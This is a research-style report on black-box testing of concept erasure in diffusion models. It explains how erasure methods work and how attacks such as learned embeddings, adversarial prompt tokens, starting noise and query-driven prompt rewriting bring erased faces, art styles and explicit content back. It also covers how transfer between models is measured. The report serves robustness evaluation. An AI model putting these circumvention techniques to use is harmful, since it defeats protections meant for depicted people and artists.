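# Black-box testing of concept erasure in diffusion models

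## How concepts are erased from a diffusion model, and what "erased" can mean

Concept erasure edits a trained text-to-image diffusion model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an object, an artist's style, a person's face, or a kind of content. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise step by step, guided by a written prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of images from the web, and the finished models can imitate living artists and depict real people, whether or not anyone wanted that. Erasure is meant to remove one such ability without retraining the whole model.

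The original model is the model before the edit. In most studies it is Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. The erased model is the edited version, and the target concept is what the edit is meant to remove. The obvious test of an erased model is to type the concept's name and check whether the image shows it. In black-box testing, the tester also tries other inputs that might bring the concept back, without knowing which erasure method the developer used or computing anything through the erased model's weights.

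Developers have two older options, filtering a model's output and retraining on cleaned data, but both have drawbacks. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that anyone with an open model's code can switch off its output filter. Retraining takes a lot of computation and may not work. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on a dataset filtered to remove explicit images, and on 4,703 test prompts it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

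### How a prompt becomes an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An encoder network compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent z. All the diffusion happens on latents, and a decoder turns them back into images.

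Training works by spoiling images and having a network estimate the damage. The procedure takes a captioned image, encodes it, picks a random step t, and mixes in random Gaussian noise ε to give a noisy latent z_t; at high t almost nothing of the image is left. A large network, the U-Net, receives z_t, the step t and a representation c of the caption, and predicts the noise. Its error is

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖²

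where θ stands for the network's weights and ε_θ for its prediction. Training lowers this error on average over images, captions, steps and noise. The loss contains no list of concepts, and nothing in the network corresponds to a file marked "dog" that an engineer could delete. Whatever the weights hold about dogs is whatever lowered the error on pictures of dogs.

Generation runs the other way, from noise to image. Given the prompt "a photo of an English springer" (a breed of spaniel), the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a stored vector for each one, its token embedding. A text encoder then turns the sequence of embeddings into the vectors c, in which each word's vector also reflects the words around it. The image starts as a latent of random noise, and different starting noise produces a different springer. The U-Net predicts the noise in the latent,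 and the sampler removes some of it. The two repeat this, often for 50 steps, until the latent is clean and the decoder can turn it into an image.

The words reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each location in the half-formed image supplies a query vector. Each text vector c_i supplies a key, W_k c_i, and a value, W_v c_i, where W_k and W_v are matrices fixed by training. With the queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the layer computes

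softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

so that a location takes in more of a word's value the better its query matches that word's key. The softmax weights for a single word, laid out over the image, form that word's attention map. One would expect the map for "springer" to be strong where the dog is.

Cross-attention brings the prompt into the model, but other parts of the model produce much of the image. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which parts of the image exchange information with each other, contributed car features in both cases.

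One more device matters, because an erasure method turns it around. In classifier-free guidance the U-Net makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t) + α [ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅, t)]

The bracketed term is the direction that the prompt adds. A scale α above 1 pushes the image further in that direction, and 7.5 is a common setting.

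### Four erasure methods

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for benchmarking erasure, sorts the techniques into three groups. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights over many small steps, closed-form editing computes new weights in one calculation, and interventions at generation time leave the weights unchanged. The four methods that matter most for black-box testing all date from 2023 and change the weights.

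Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, aims to reduce the probability of generating an image x more when the original model associates x more strongly with the concept c.

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c|x)^η

The exponent η sets the strength. Bayes' rule rewrites P_old(c|x) in terms of P_old(x|c) and P_old(x), and the gradient of the logarithm then splits into pieces that a diffusion model already supplies, since its noise predictions stand in for such gradients. The result is a target for the new model's prediction when the prompt names the concept:

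ε_old(z_t, ∅, t) − η [ε_old(z_t, c, t) − ε_old(z_t, ∅, t)]

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. Training needs no collected images, because the model being trained generates a partly denoised picture from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model makes the two predictions, and an update moves the new model's prediction towards the target. The ESD experiments used 1,000 updates. After training, if the prediction for the empty prompt is unchanged, guidance multiplies the old "springer" direction by −αη, so typing "springer" steers the picture away from springers.

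ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the other layers. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it when the prompt contained the painter's name and left other styles mostly alone, while ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. The tests on whole objects used ESD-u, and an image classifier judged the results. After "English springer" was erased, the share of pictures of it that the classifier recognised fell from 92.5% to 6.2%, and accuracy on nine other object classes fell from 76.6% to 62.6%. Erasing churches lowered their recognition rate only from 73.8% to 54.2%, as the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the building.

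Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from a different question, namely what the model should draw instead. In their method, Concept Ablation, the user names an anchor concept, usually a broader category that contains the target. Grumpy Cat, a particular cat famous on the internet, becomes "cat"; a Van Gogh painting becomes "painting"; a springer could become "dog". For Grumpy Cat the authors had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 images from them with the original model, and then put "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat" in the prompts. Training shrinks the gap between two predictions on the same noisy image:

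‖ε_θ(z_t, c_anchor, t) − ε_θ(z_t, c_target, t)‖

The procedure holds the first term fixed at each update, so "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the reverse. A second version uses the ordinary training loss on deliberately mismatched pairs, such as a picture of some other cat captioned "photo of Grumpy Cat". The first version converged faster and did less harm to neighbouring concepts. The authors first tried maximising the loss on pictures of the target, but this damaged neighbouring concepts.

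When they changed only the text embedding in their tests, a slight misspelling of the name brought the concept back. Changing the cross-attention matrices made the erasure robust to such misspellings.

Forget-Me-Not, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, specifies no replacement at all. It needs a few pictures of the target. Each training step adds noise to one of them, runs the U-Net with a prompt that contains the concept, and collects the attention maps belonging to the concept's tokens from the cross-attention layers. The loss is the sum of their squares:

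L = Σ ‖attention map of the concept's tokens‖²

Minimizing the loss leaves the word with little influence on any part of the image. This can take as few as 35 steps, or about half a minute. The loss has no term for what the image should look like or for whether the rest of the network could still generate the concept.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, dispenses with training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat W_k and W_v as linear maps and solve for replacements. Let E be the concepts to erase, each with text embedding c_i and a destination embedding c′_i, and let P be the concepts to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

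Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c′_i‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum sends each erased name to the output that its destination used to have; the second keeps the preserved names where they were. Because the expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

W = (Σ_E W_old c′_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The edit might map an artist's name to "art" or to the empty prompt. It leaves everything in the U-Net outside those two sets of matrices unchanged. It takes under a minute, and it could erase up to 100 artists at once before image quality suffered. On the springer test, recognition fell from 92.5% to 0.2% and accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 76.6% to 78.9%, both better results than ESD-u's.

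These methods are old for the field, but researchers still compare new ones against them. Mansi and colleagues include ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE among their twelve techniques and still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model. The methods can also be used with newer architectures. One of the comparison methods in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses a version of the ESD loss adapted to flow-matching models, which are related to diffusion models but predict a velocity instead of noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE suits any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. However, two studies of "ESD" may be testing rather different edits, because settings vary. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, runs ESD-x for 200 updates per erasure step at ten times the original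 learning rate.

### The concept's name as the handle

All four methods identify the concept by its name. ESD computes its target from the original model's response to the name. Concept Ablation puts the name in its training prompts, and UCE multiplies matrices by the name's embedding. Forget-Me-Not looks up where the name's tokens sit in the prompt. It depends least on the name, because it also uses pictures and, for concepts that are hard to put into words, offers an optional first step called textual inversion, which learns a new token embedding from example images. Even then, the loss acts on the attention that particular text vectors receive.

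*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods as generally mapping the concept to a fixed generic concept or to an empty prompt. That description fits UCE and Concept Ablation well. It fits ESD and Forget-Me-Not more loosely, since ESD pushes the model away from the concept and Forget-Me-Not suppresses the word's influence. All four methods train how the model responds when the input contains the concept's name or something close to it.

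ESD-u is a partial exception. It alters layers that do not take the text as direct input, so it also affects images generated from prompts that never mention the target. But its training examples still come from the target's name.

### Two claims in one word

"The model has erased springers" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that prompts naming the breed no longer produce it. The stronger claim is that no input can produce a springer, including other wording, a learned vector in place of a word, a chosen starting noise, or a half-finished picture. A tester can check the weaker claim by generating images from prompts that name the breed and counting the springers. Because the stronger claim also covers inputs nobody has tried, a tester can refute it by producing one springer but can't prove it by failing to produce one, even after a thousand attempts.

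The founding papers made different claims. Zhang and colleagues define forgetting as separating the concept's prompts from the visual content, which is almost exactly the weak claim. Kumari and colleagues likewise promise that the model will not generate the target given its text condition. The ESD paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the method removes concepts permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Its introduction softens this to "cannot be easily circumvented".

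Tests on the English springer show that a model can satisfy the weak claim and still produce the erased concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, erased the breed from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures per test. The original model drew a recognisable springer 93.6% of the time. After erasure with UCE, prompting with the breed's name produced one 0.0% of the time, which satisfies the weak claim. Pham and colleagues then froze the erased model's weights and used textual inversion to learn one new token embedding from photographs of springers. With that embedding in place of the name, the model drew springers 69.6% of the time. The same procedure raised the rate from 0.2% to 48.2% for ESD and from 0.0% to 32.6% for Concept Ablation. How much of the recovered dog comes from the embedding and how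 much from the model is a separate question, but the user gets a picture of a springer in either case.

Forget-Me-Not's results were less consistent. In these tests, the springer's rate stayed at 0.0% with both the name and the learned vector, but the French horn's rose from 0.0% with the name to 59.0% with the vector. In a separate study, *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied Forget-Me-Not to the springer and found that the breed's plain name still produced the dog 69% of the time, so their erased model failed even the weak claim. Different training settings probably explain the discrepancy.

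*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) proposes two mechanisms of erasure. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the model's response to the prompt but leaves its ability to draw the concept intact. In destruction-based removal, the edit lowers the likelihood of images of the concept, whatever the prompt. The paper also explains why the ordinary test, prompting for the concept by name, cannot distinguish the two. A model with "dog" erased returns a coherent picture of something else when asked for a dog. But a diffusion model also returns a coherent picture when prompted with random letters, so this result could mean either that the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or that the word "dog" has stopped working as a prompt.

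The strong claim, that no input can make the model produce the concept, also has difficulties. A developer who erases springer spaniels normally wants to keep dogs, other spaniels and brown-and-white coats. A model that retains all of these might produce something very like a springer from a description of its parts. Whether this counts as failed erasure depends on where one draws the boundary of the concept, and a breed has no sharp boundary. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a model retrained from scratch without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles him, because generative models generalise beyond their data. Taken literally, then, the strong claim could be false even of a model that never saw those images. A fairer standard would require the erased model to produce the concept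 no more readily than such a model would.

### The erasure trustworthiness problem

Han and colleagues call the gap between the two claims the erasure trustworthiness problem. They argue that existing erasure methods only shift the mapping from text to image and that the model can still generate the visual content, which leaves a way to restore the concept. A year earlier, Pham and colleagues had proposed a similar hypothesis, that erasure amounts to a form of input filtering in which the modified model blocks the familiar wording and little else.

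Pham and colleagues used the erased model's weights to find their vector. Han and colleagues make the question harder to answer and closer to ordinary use by assuming that the tester does not know the erasure method and cannot optimise against the erased model. The tester must therefore find an input elsewhere, without knowing whether it will work on the erased model. A vector that Han and colleagues found using only the original model made the UCE-erased model generate springers 47% of the time, compared with 1% for the breed's name. Their experiments cover four methods on one base model, so their general claim is well supported for those four but still needs to be tested on others.

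How much the gap matters depends on who is relying on the claim. Artists have a stake because users found early on that adding "in the style of" and a name to a prompt would imitate a working artist. Kumari and colleagues present erasure as a way for creators to opt out of a model after it has been trained. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above genuine works by similar artists at 3.16, and ESD-x brought the score down to 1.12. This helps artists who mainly worry about casual imitation by name, and the weak claim may be nearly all they need, but it offers less protection against someone determined to copy their work.

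People whose faces a model can draw are more exposed, because someone who wants a fake picture of a particular person has a reason to keep trying after prompting with the name fails. They may also have a right under European data protection law to have their personal data deleted, with exceptions, though how that right applies to trained models is still in dispute. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing someone's data from training and suppressing their likeness in the output are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. All four methods here suppress the likeness without undoing the original training on the person's pictures.

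Bogen and colleagues write that suppression may be sufficient, depending on the law in question, and that it may matter whether exposing the content takes atypical, adversarial use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can use this argument because it can monitor prompts, filter images and limit what users can input. A publisher that releases the weights has none of those controls. The ESD paper offered erasure as a way to make weights safe to distribute, but strangers can choose every input to a released model, so only the strong claim would justify calling the weights safe.

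## What a black-box tester knows and can do

A company that hosts a model with an erased concept decides what outsiders can send to it and what they get back. Published black-box tests differ in the inputs and outputs they need, and some could not be run on an ordinary text-to-image website.

None of these black-box methods computes gradients through the erased model. Gradients show how to change an input slightly to move the output towards the target concept, so a search can use them to improve the input over many small steps. Han and colleagues run such a search on the original model and use the resulting embedding on the erased one. In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) prepare text prompts in advance using only a text encoder. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) describe BEAP,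 a probe in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the images that the erased model returns.

### Four levels of access

| What the tester holds | What the tester knows | What the tester submits | What comes back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The erased model's full weights | Target concept, architecture and often the erasure method | Text, embeddings, images or starting noise | Images, gradients and all internal values | Pham and colleagues' learned vector |
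| The erased model's text encoder | Target concept and encoder, but not the erasure method | Text | Images, which play no part in the search | Ring-A-Bell |
| The original model, as a surrogate | Target concept and base architecture, but not the erasure method | An embedding or starting noise found on the original model | Images | Han and colleagues |
| No part of the model | Target concept only | Text, within a query budget | Images, which guide the next prompts | BEAP |

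Researchers use the term "black-box" for everything below the first row. The differences between those rows matter most when someone tries to use a laboratory probe on a real service.

Han and colleagues' embedding is a vector that corresponds to no word, so nobody can type it into a prompt box. To use it, a tester needs either a service that accepts uploaded embeddings or a private copy of the erased model. A tester with a private copy also has the weights and is choosing not to optimise on them. The search for the embedding also requires the original model and pictures of the target concept, which rules out commercial models whose original version was never public. The search produces a set of candidate embeddings, so the tester also needs to see images from the erased model to find out which candidate works.

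Ring-A-Bell produces ordinary text tokens, which any prompt box accepts. It searches for tokens that the text encoder places near a chosen point, so it depends on the erased model's encoder placing them there too. A tester can meet this requirement with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the encoder is public and edits such as ESD and UCE don't change it. Komaei Koma and colleagues object that the encoder may be unavailable in realistic deployments. Hsu and colleagues also tried their Ring-A-Bell prompts on Midjourney and three other online services, where outsiders can't easily check whether the encoders match.

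BEAP assumes the least about the model, but it needs a service that allows many queries. It submits ten prompts per round for up to ten rounds, so each starting prompt can require up to 100 images. Komaei Koma and colleagues exclude services that allow far fewer queries, delay their responses or withhold the images. The tester also needs other tools, including a language model, a text encoder obtained elsewhere and detectors to score the images. The experiments kept to query-only access, but they used erased copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the safety filters switched off, so they left out obstacles that a real service might add.

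### Static and adaptive probes

A tester finishes designing a static probe before accessing the erased model, but changes an adaptive probe in response to that model's behaviour or weights. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) tests erasure against both kinds. Its static adversary knows nothing about the deployed model and works from the concept's meaning or a surrogate model, while its adaptive adversary knows everything about the deployed model, including the weights and the erasure procedure. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) also pairs static probes with black-box access and adaptive probes with white-box access.

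BEAP is adaptive, because each round of prompts depends on the previous round's images, but it never uses the erased model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private therefore prevents gradient searches on its own model but not trial and error. To hinder trial and error, it would have to use its control over prompts and images.

### Knowing which concept to look for

Every tester in the table knows the target concept from the start. Han and colleagues need pictures of it, Hsu and colleagues need pairs of prompts with and without it, and BEAP needs a starting prompt that describes it and a detector that recognises it. A researcher who erased springers from a model knows the target, but an outsider may not, because a publisher can release an edited model without listing what it removed.

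Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, set out to discover the list. Their method, TRACER, compares the erased model's weights W′ with the original weights W. The difference, ΔW = W′ − W, records the edit. Suppose UCE has redirected the word "springer", whose text vector is x. The new matrix now responds to x very differently from the old one, while its responses to preserved words have barely moved. The size of the change is

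‖ΔW x‖² = xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW) x

so the matrix ΔWᵀΔW contains enough information to work out how strongly the edit affects any candidate word. TRACER rescales and combines such matrices from across the network. It also discounts directions that much of the vocabulary shares, since these would give many words high scores whatever the publisher had erased. It then picks the name that accounts for most of the edit, looks for the name that accounts for most of what remains, and repeats. A sharp fall in how clearly the leading candidate stands out tells it where to stop, which also gives an estimate of the number of erased concepts. The search takes seconds and generates no images.

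In tests on three text-to-image models, TRACER usually identified the exact set of erased objects. Its lowest score in any setting was 94% for objects and 92% for artists' styles. However, TRACER requires both sets of weights, so a black-box tester cannot use it.

The closest option that doesn't need the erased model's weights is a slower method that Deng and colleagues used for comparison. It generates images for every candidate name with both the original and the erased model, then ranks the names by how much the evidence of each concept declines. Deng and colleagues gave it 1,000 object names and the true number of erased concepts. For ESD, it found 82% of the targets when one concept had been erased, 33% when there were three, and 16% when there were five. For UCE, it found 92%, 69% and 37%. Erasing a concept also damages its neighbours, so a related breed might rank highly even though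 nobody meant to erase it. Even a single image for each of the 1,000 names would take ten times BEAP's budget.

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) poses the query-only version of this problem for language models. The attacker can make a limited number of queries and knows some prompts outside the forgotten set, but does not have the original model.

The usual assumption is thus reasonable for researchers testing their own erasures and for auditors whom the developer has briefed. It is less reasonable for an outsider who can only enter prompts. A list of erased concepts is especially sensitive when the concepts are people, because it would reveal who was selected for protection. Deng and colleagues left faces out of their experiments because the erasure methods they tried also damaged unrelated images, so their results do not show whether TRACER could recover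 such a list.

### What success and failure prove

The case for using black-box results as evidence about both kinds of tester has five steps:

1. Anyone with the erased model's weights can run the model, and can therefore submit any text, embedding or starting noise that a black-box tester could submit.
2. Every black-box probe is therefore also available to someone with the weights.
3. If a black-box probe makes the model draw a springer, the model has failed against both testers.
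4. Someone with the weights can do more, such as follow gradients or retrain the model.
5. If every black-box probe fails, someone with the weights may still succeed.

This argument applies to the erased model itself. A hosted product may add filters, so a prompt that works on the bare model may fail on the product. The third step assumes that the springer comes from the model's remaining ability to draw it. That is less certain when the probe starts from noise computed from a photograph of a springer, because the noise may already contain much of the picture.

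*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) considers an attacker who can do more than a black-box tester because they have the model's weights. The attacker also has data resembling what the model was supposed to retain, and tries to reverse the unlearning itself. Passing any number of typed-prompt tests would not show that a model can resist this attack.

A test that finds nothing cannot prove the strong claim, even if the tester has the weights. But a white-box test that finds nothing is more reassuring than an equally thorough black-box test with the same result, because the white-box tester had more ways to find the concept.

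### Whether the black-box setting is harder

Han and colleagues call the black-box setting significantly challenging. The difficulty is for the tester, so the test is easier for the erased model to pass. A developer who reports that erasure withstood a "harder" black-box attack may be reporting a result against a weaker attacker.

A tester can measure how much the weights help by running the same probe with and without them. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this in *M-ErasureBench* for ten everyday classes, including dogs, ships and cars, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One probe was textual inversion, run on either the erased model or the original. The other ran the generation process backwards from a reference image, again on either model, to get starting noise, and then generated from that noise with an empty prompt. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts.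 The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target concept.

| Erasure method | Concept's name | Embedding learned on erased model | Embedding learned on original model | Noise from erased model | Noise from original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 91.1 | 41.2 | 92.9 | 57.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 90.4 | 35.7 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 56.0 | 12.4 | 94.4 | 79.0 |

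Losing access to the weights cut the success rate of learned embeddings by more than half. Weng and colleagues recovered part of that loss by adding slight random noise to the reference images before learning the embedding on the original model. Success rose to 74.0% against ESD and 54.2% against UCE, but barely changed against Receler. For starting noise, access to the weights helped against ESD and Receler but made no difference against UCE, probably because an empty prompt makes little use of UCE's edit.

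Comparisons between different searches are less consistent. Han and colleagues compared their transferred embeddings with embeddings that textual inversion had learned directly on each of four erased models. The direct embeddings did better for the springer, averaging 57.0% against 42.8%, but the transferred ones did better for Van Gogh's style, averaging 45.3% against 39.5%. The Van Gogh result means that a good search on the original model can beat a simpler one on the erased model. It does not mean that less access is an advantage, because a tester with the weights could have run Han and colleagues' search too.

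Tests on explicit images show the same thing with text prompts. Mansi, Kori and colleagues attacked a UCE-erased model with MMA-Diffusion, a static probe that they classify as surrogate-based. It succeeded 86.7% of the time, while two white-box searches, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded 66.7% and 43.0% of the time. The three probes are not exactly comparable because they produced explicit images at different rates even on the original model (96.8%, 98.9% and 79.7%, respectively). Those differences are too small to explain the gap on UCE, but they matter for ESD, where MMA-Diffusion scored higher than UnlearnDiffAtk (87.3% against 76.1%) but fell further below its own rate on the original model.

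BEAP also outperformed UnlearnDiffAtk, averaging 97.8% against 56.2% over five erasure methods. A developer therefore cannot treat a published white-box score as the most that a black-box tester could achieve, because a particular white-box search may be poor even though access to weights makes more searches possible.

### Whether it is more realistic

Weng and colleagues write that white-box access is "rarely realistic". *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* says an attacker could realistically have the model's parameters, because providers often release their models, and gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its example. The disagreement is largely about which models the authors have in mind.

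The black-box assumption is natural for a hosted service, because most users see only a prompt box and an image. BEAP assumes roughly this level of access. Han and colleagues' setting fits a narrower group of services, which run an edited version of a public model and let users supply their own embeddings. Weng and colleagues argue that attacks through embeddings and starting noise matter in practice, because personalisation tools use learned embeddings and image-editing tools use starting noise recovered from a picture. A service that offers either feature exposes more of its model than one that accepts only prompts.

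The argument that black-box access is a realistic assumption mostly fails when the weights can be downloaded. Anyone who downloads an erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can compute gradients through it, and Gandikota and colleagues promoted ESD for models released this way. A person who has the weights may still prefer a black-box probe because it takes little effort, especially if someone else has already found a working embedding. But the developer has no reason to assume that everyone will limit themselves to black-box probes.

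Weights that start out private may later be released deliberately, and Mansi, Kori and colleagues list reverse engineering, model extraction, online breaches and insiders as other ways for an attacker to obtain them. A company that hosts its model can reasonably use black-box tests to estimate what its customers might do, but it would need white-box tests to know how well the erasure would hold if the weights leaked.

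## Why an input that defeats one erased model often fails on another

Someone who has the weights of one erased model can search for an input that brings back the target concept, then try it on another erased model whose weights are private. The input transfers if it works there too. Han and colleagues measured transfer for two white-box probes, UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion. Inputs that brought back dogs usually worked on other erased models, but inputs that brought back a particular person's face often did not.

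### Two searches through an erased model

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks for a few extra tokens to put in front of an ordinary prompt. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed Forget-Me-Not.) The search relies on the fact that a diffusion model can classify pictures. Take a picture of a church, add noise, and measure how badly the erased model predicts that noise when given a caption c:

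e(c) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ̂(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here θ̂ stands for the erased model's weights, and the average runs over noise samples and steps. The caption with the lowest error is the model's best guess at what the picture shows. If all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of caption c_i as roughly

exp(−e(c_i)) / Σ_j exp(−e(c_j))

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for the prompt c′ that maximises this probability for a picture of the target concept. The other captions' errors don't depend on c′, so the attack only has to minimise e(c′). That error is the ordinary training loss, but the attack optimises the prompt while keeping the weights fixed.

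Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot follow the gradient directly. At each of 40 steps, it adjusts the token embeddings in the direction that lowers the error, then replaces them with real tokens. It adds three tokens to the prompt for objects and styles, and five for explicit content. The rest of the prompt still names the concept. A search for one object prompt took about 31 minutes on a single workstation GPU.

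UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of 50 church prompts that produced a church on ESD from 14% to 60%. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the share rose from 2% to 36%. Forget-Me-Not did much worse, failing on at least 96% of prompts for all four objects tested. For Van Gogh's style, the share rose from 2% to 32% on ESD and from 62% to 94% on UCE, where the edit had mostly failed before the attack began.

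Gradients may contribute less to the attacks' success than these figures suggest. In a test on explicit images, ESD failed on 20.4% of the original prompts. Adding random text, with up to 40 tries per prompt, raised the failure rate to 57.8%, compared with 76.1% for the gradient-based UnlearnDiffAtk.

Concept Inversion, the probe that Pham and colleagues used to recover springers, drops the requirement that the input consist of real tokens. It replaces the concept's name with a placeholder, as in "a photo of S", and uses textual inversion to learn the placeholder's embedding v:

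v* = argmin_v average of ‖ε − ε_θ̂(z_t, c(v), t)‖²

where c(v) is the encoded prompt with v in the placeholder's position. The error is the same one that UnlearnDiffAtk minimises, but v can be any point in the embedding space, including the gaps between words. Pham and colleagues used 30 pictures and 1,000 steps for each object, and 25 pictures and 5,000 steps for each face.

They tried it on all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023, including three not yet described in this report. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw substitute pictures when given the concept's name. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights unchanged and steer each denoising step away from the concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the target, averaged separately over ten objects and two actors' faces. The original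 model scored 77.9% on the objects and 90.9% on the faces.

| Erasure method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned embedding | Faces, by name | Faces, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
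| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Erased styles also came back. Fifty participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how closely pictures matched an artist's real work. The average across the seven methods rose from 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name to 3.7 when it used a learned embedding. Pham and colleagues also ran control experiments to test whether textual inversion can supply a concept the model never learned.

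In 2023 these results undercut the claim that erasure was permanent, but the tester needed the model's weights and had to know the erasure method. Ordinary textual inversion failed against Negative Prompt, for example, so Pham and colleagues rewrote the loss to include its steering. They learned a new embedding for every model, and researchers still do. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) uses both probes as robustness tests and learns a separate embedding on each erased model.

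### One face on four erased models

Han and colleagues tested such embeddings on models that were not used to find them. They erased Barack Obama from four copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a different method for each. They then ran Concept Inversion on each copy and tried every resulting embedding on all four. The table gives the percentage of images in which a celebrity detector recognised Obama. Prompting with his name alone gave 0% on all four models.

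| Embedding learned on | Tested on UCE | Tested on ESD | Tested on Forget-Me-Not | Tested on Concept Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 56 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| ESD | 67 | 18 | 6 | 59 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0 | 5 | 56 | 47 |
| Concept Ablation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

On average, an embedding worked 43% of the time on the model that produced it and 19% of the time on the other three. Five of the twelve transfers failed completely.

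Transfer between two models can work well in one direction and fail in the other. The embedding from ESD recovered Obama in 67% of images on the UCE model, but the embedding from UCE never recovered him on ESD. Forget-Me-Not's embedding scored 47% on Concept Ablation, and Concept Ablation's scored 0% on Forget-Me-Not.

Whether an embedding transfers depends heavily on the model receiving it. Every embedding taken from another model made Concept Ablation produce Obama at least 38% of the time, but none made ESD do so more than 5% of the time. Successful transfer to Concept Ablation may therefore be due as much to a weak edit in that model as to any general property of the embedding.

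Searching on a model did not always find the embedding that worked best on it. The UCE model drew Obama 67% of the time with ESD's embedding and 56% with its own. Concept Ablation also drew him more often with ESD's or Forget-Me-Not's embedding than with its own. The gap was wider for Van Gogh's style, where Concept Ablation scored 81% with ESD's embedding and 44% with its own. This can happen because textual inversion searches for a low noise-prediction error, which is only a stand-in for what the detector measures, and because a gradient search can stop at a mediocre solution.

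Obama is one of the harder cases. The next table shows Han and colleagues' results for seven concepts, averaged in the same way over the same four erasure methods.

| Target concept | Concept's name | Embedding on the model that produced it | Embedding on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3 | 89.0 | 81.9 |
| Jeep | 11.8 | 98.3 | 75.7 |
| English springer | 17.8 | 57.0 | 20.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 39.5 | 20.8 |
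| Marc Chagall's style | 0.5 | 72.6 | 39.2 |
| Emma Watson | 0.8 | 74.1 | 35.7 |
| Barack Obama | 0.0 | 42.8 | 19.3 |

Embeddings for dogs worked almost as well on other erased models as on the model they were found on. For the springer, an embedding found on another model worked barely better than typing the breed's name. However, the average result for the name comes almost entirely from the Forget-Me-Not model, which had never properly erased the breed.

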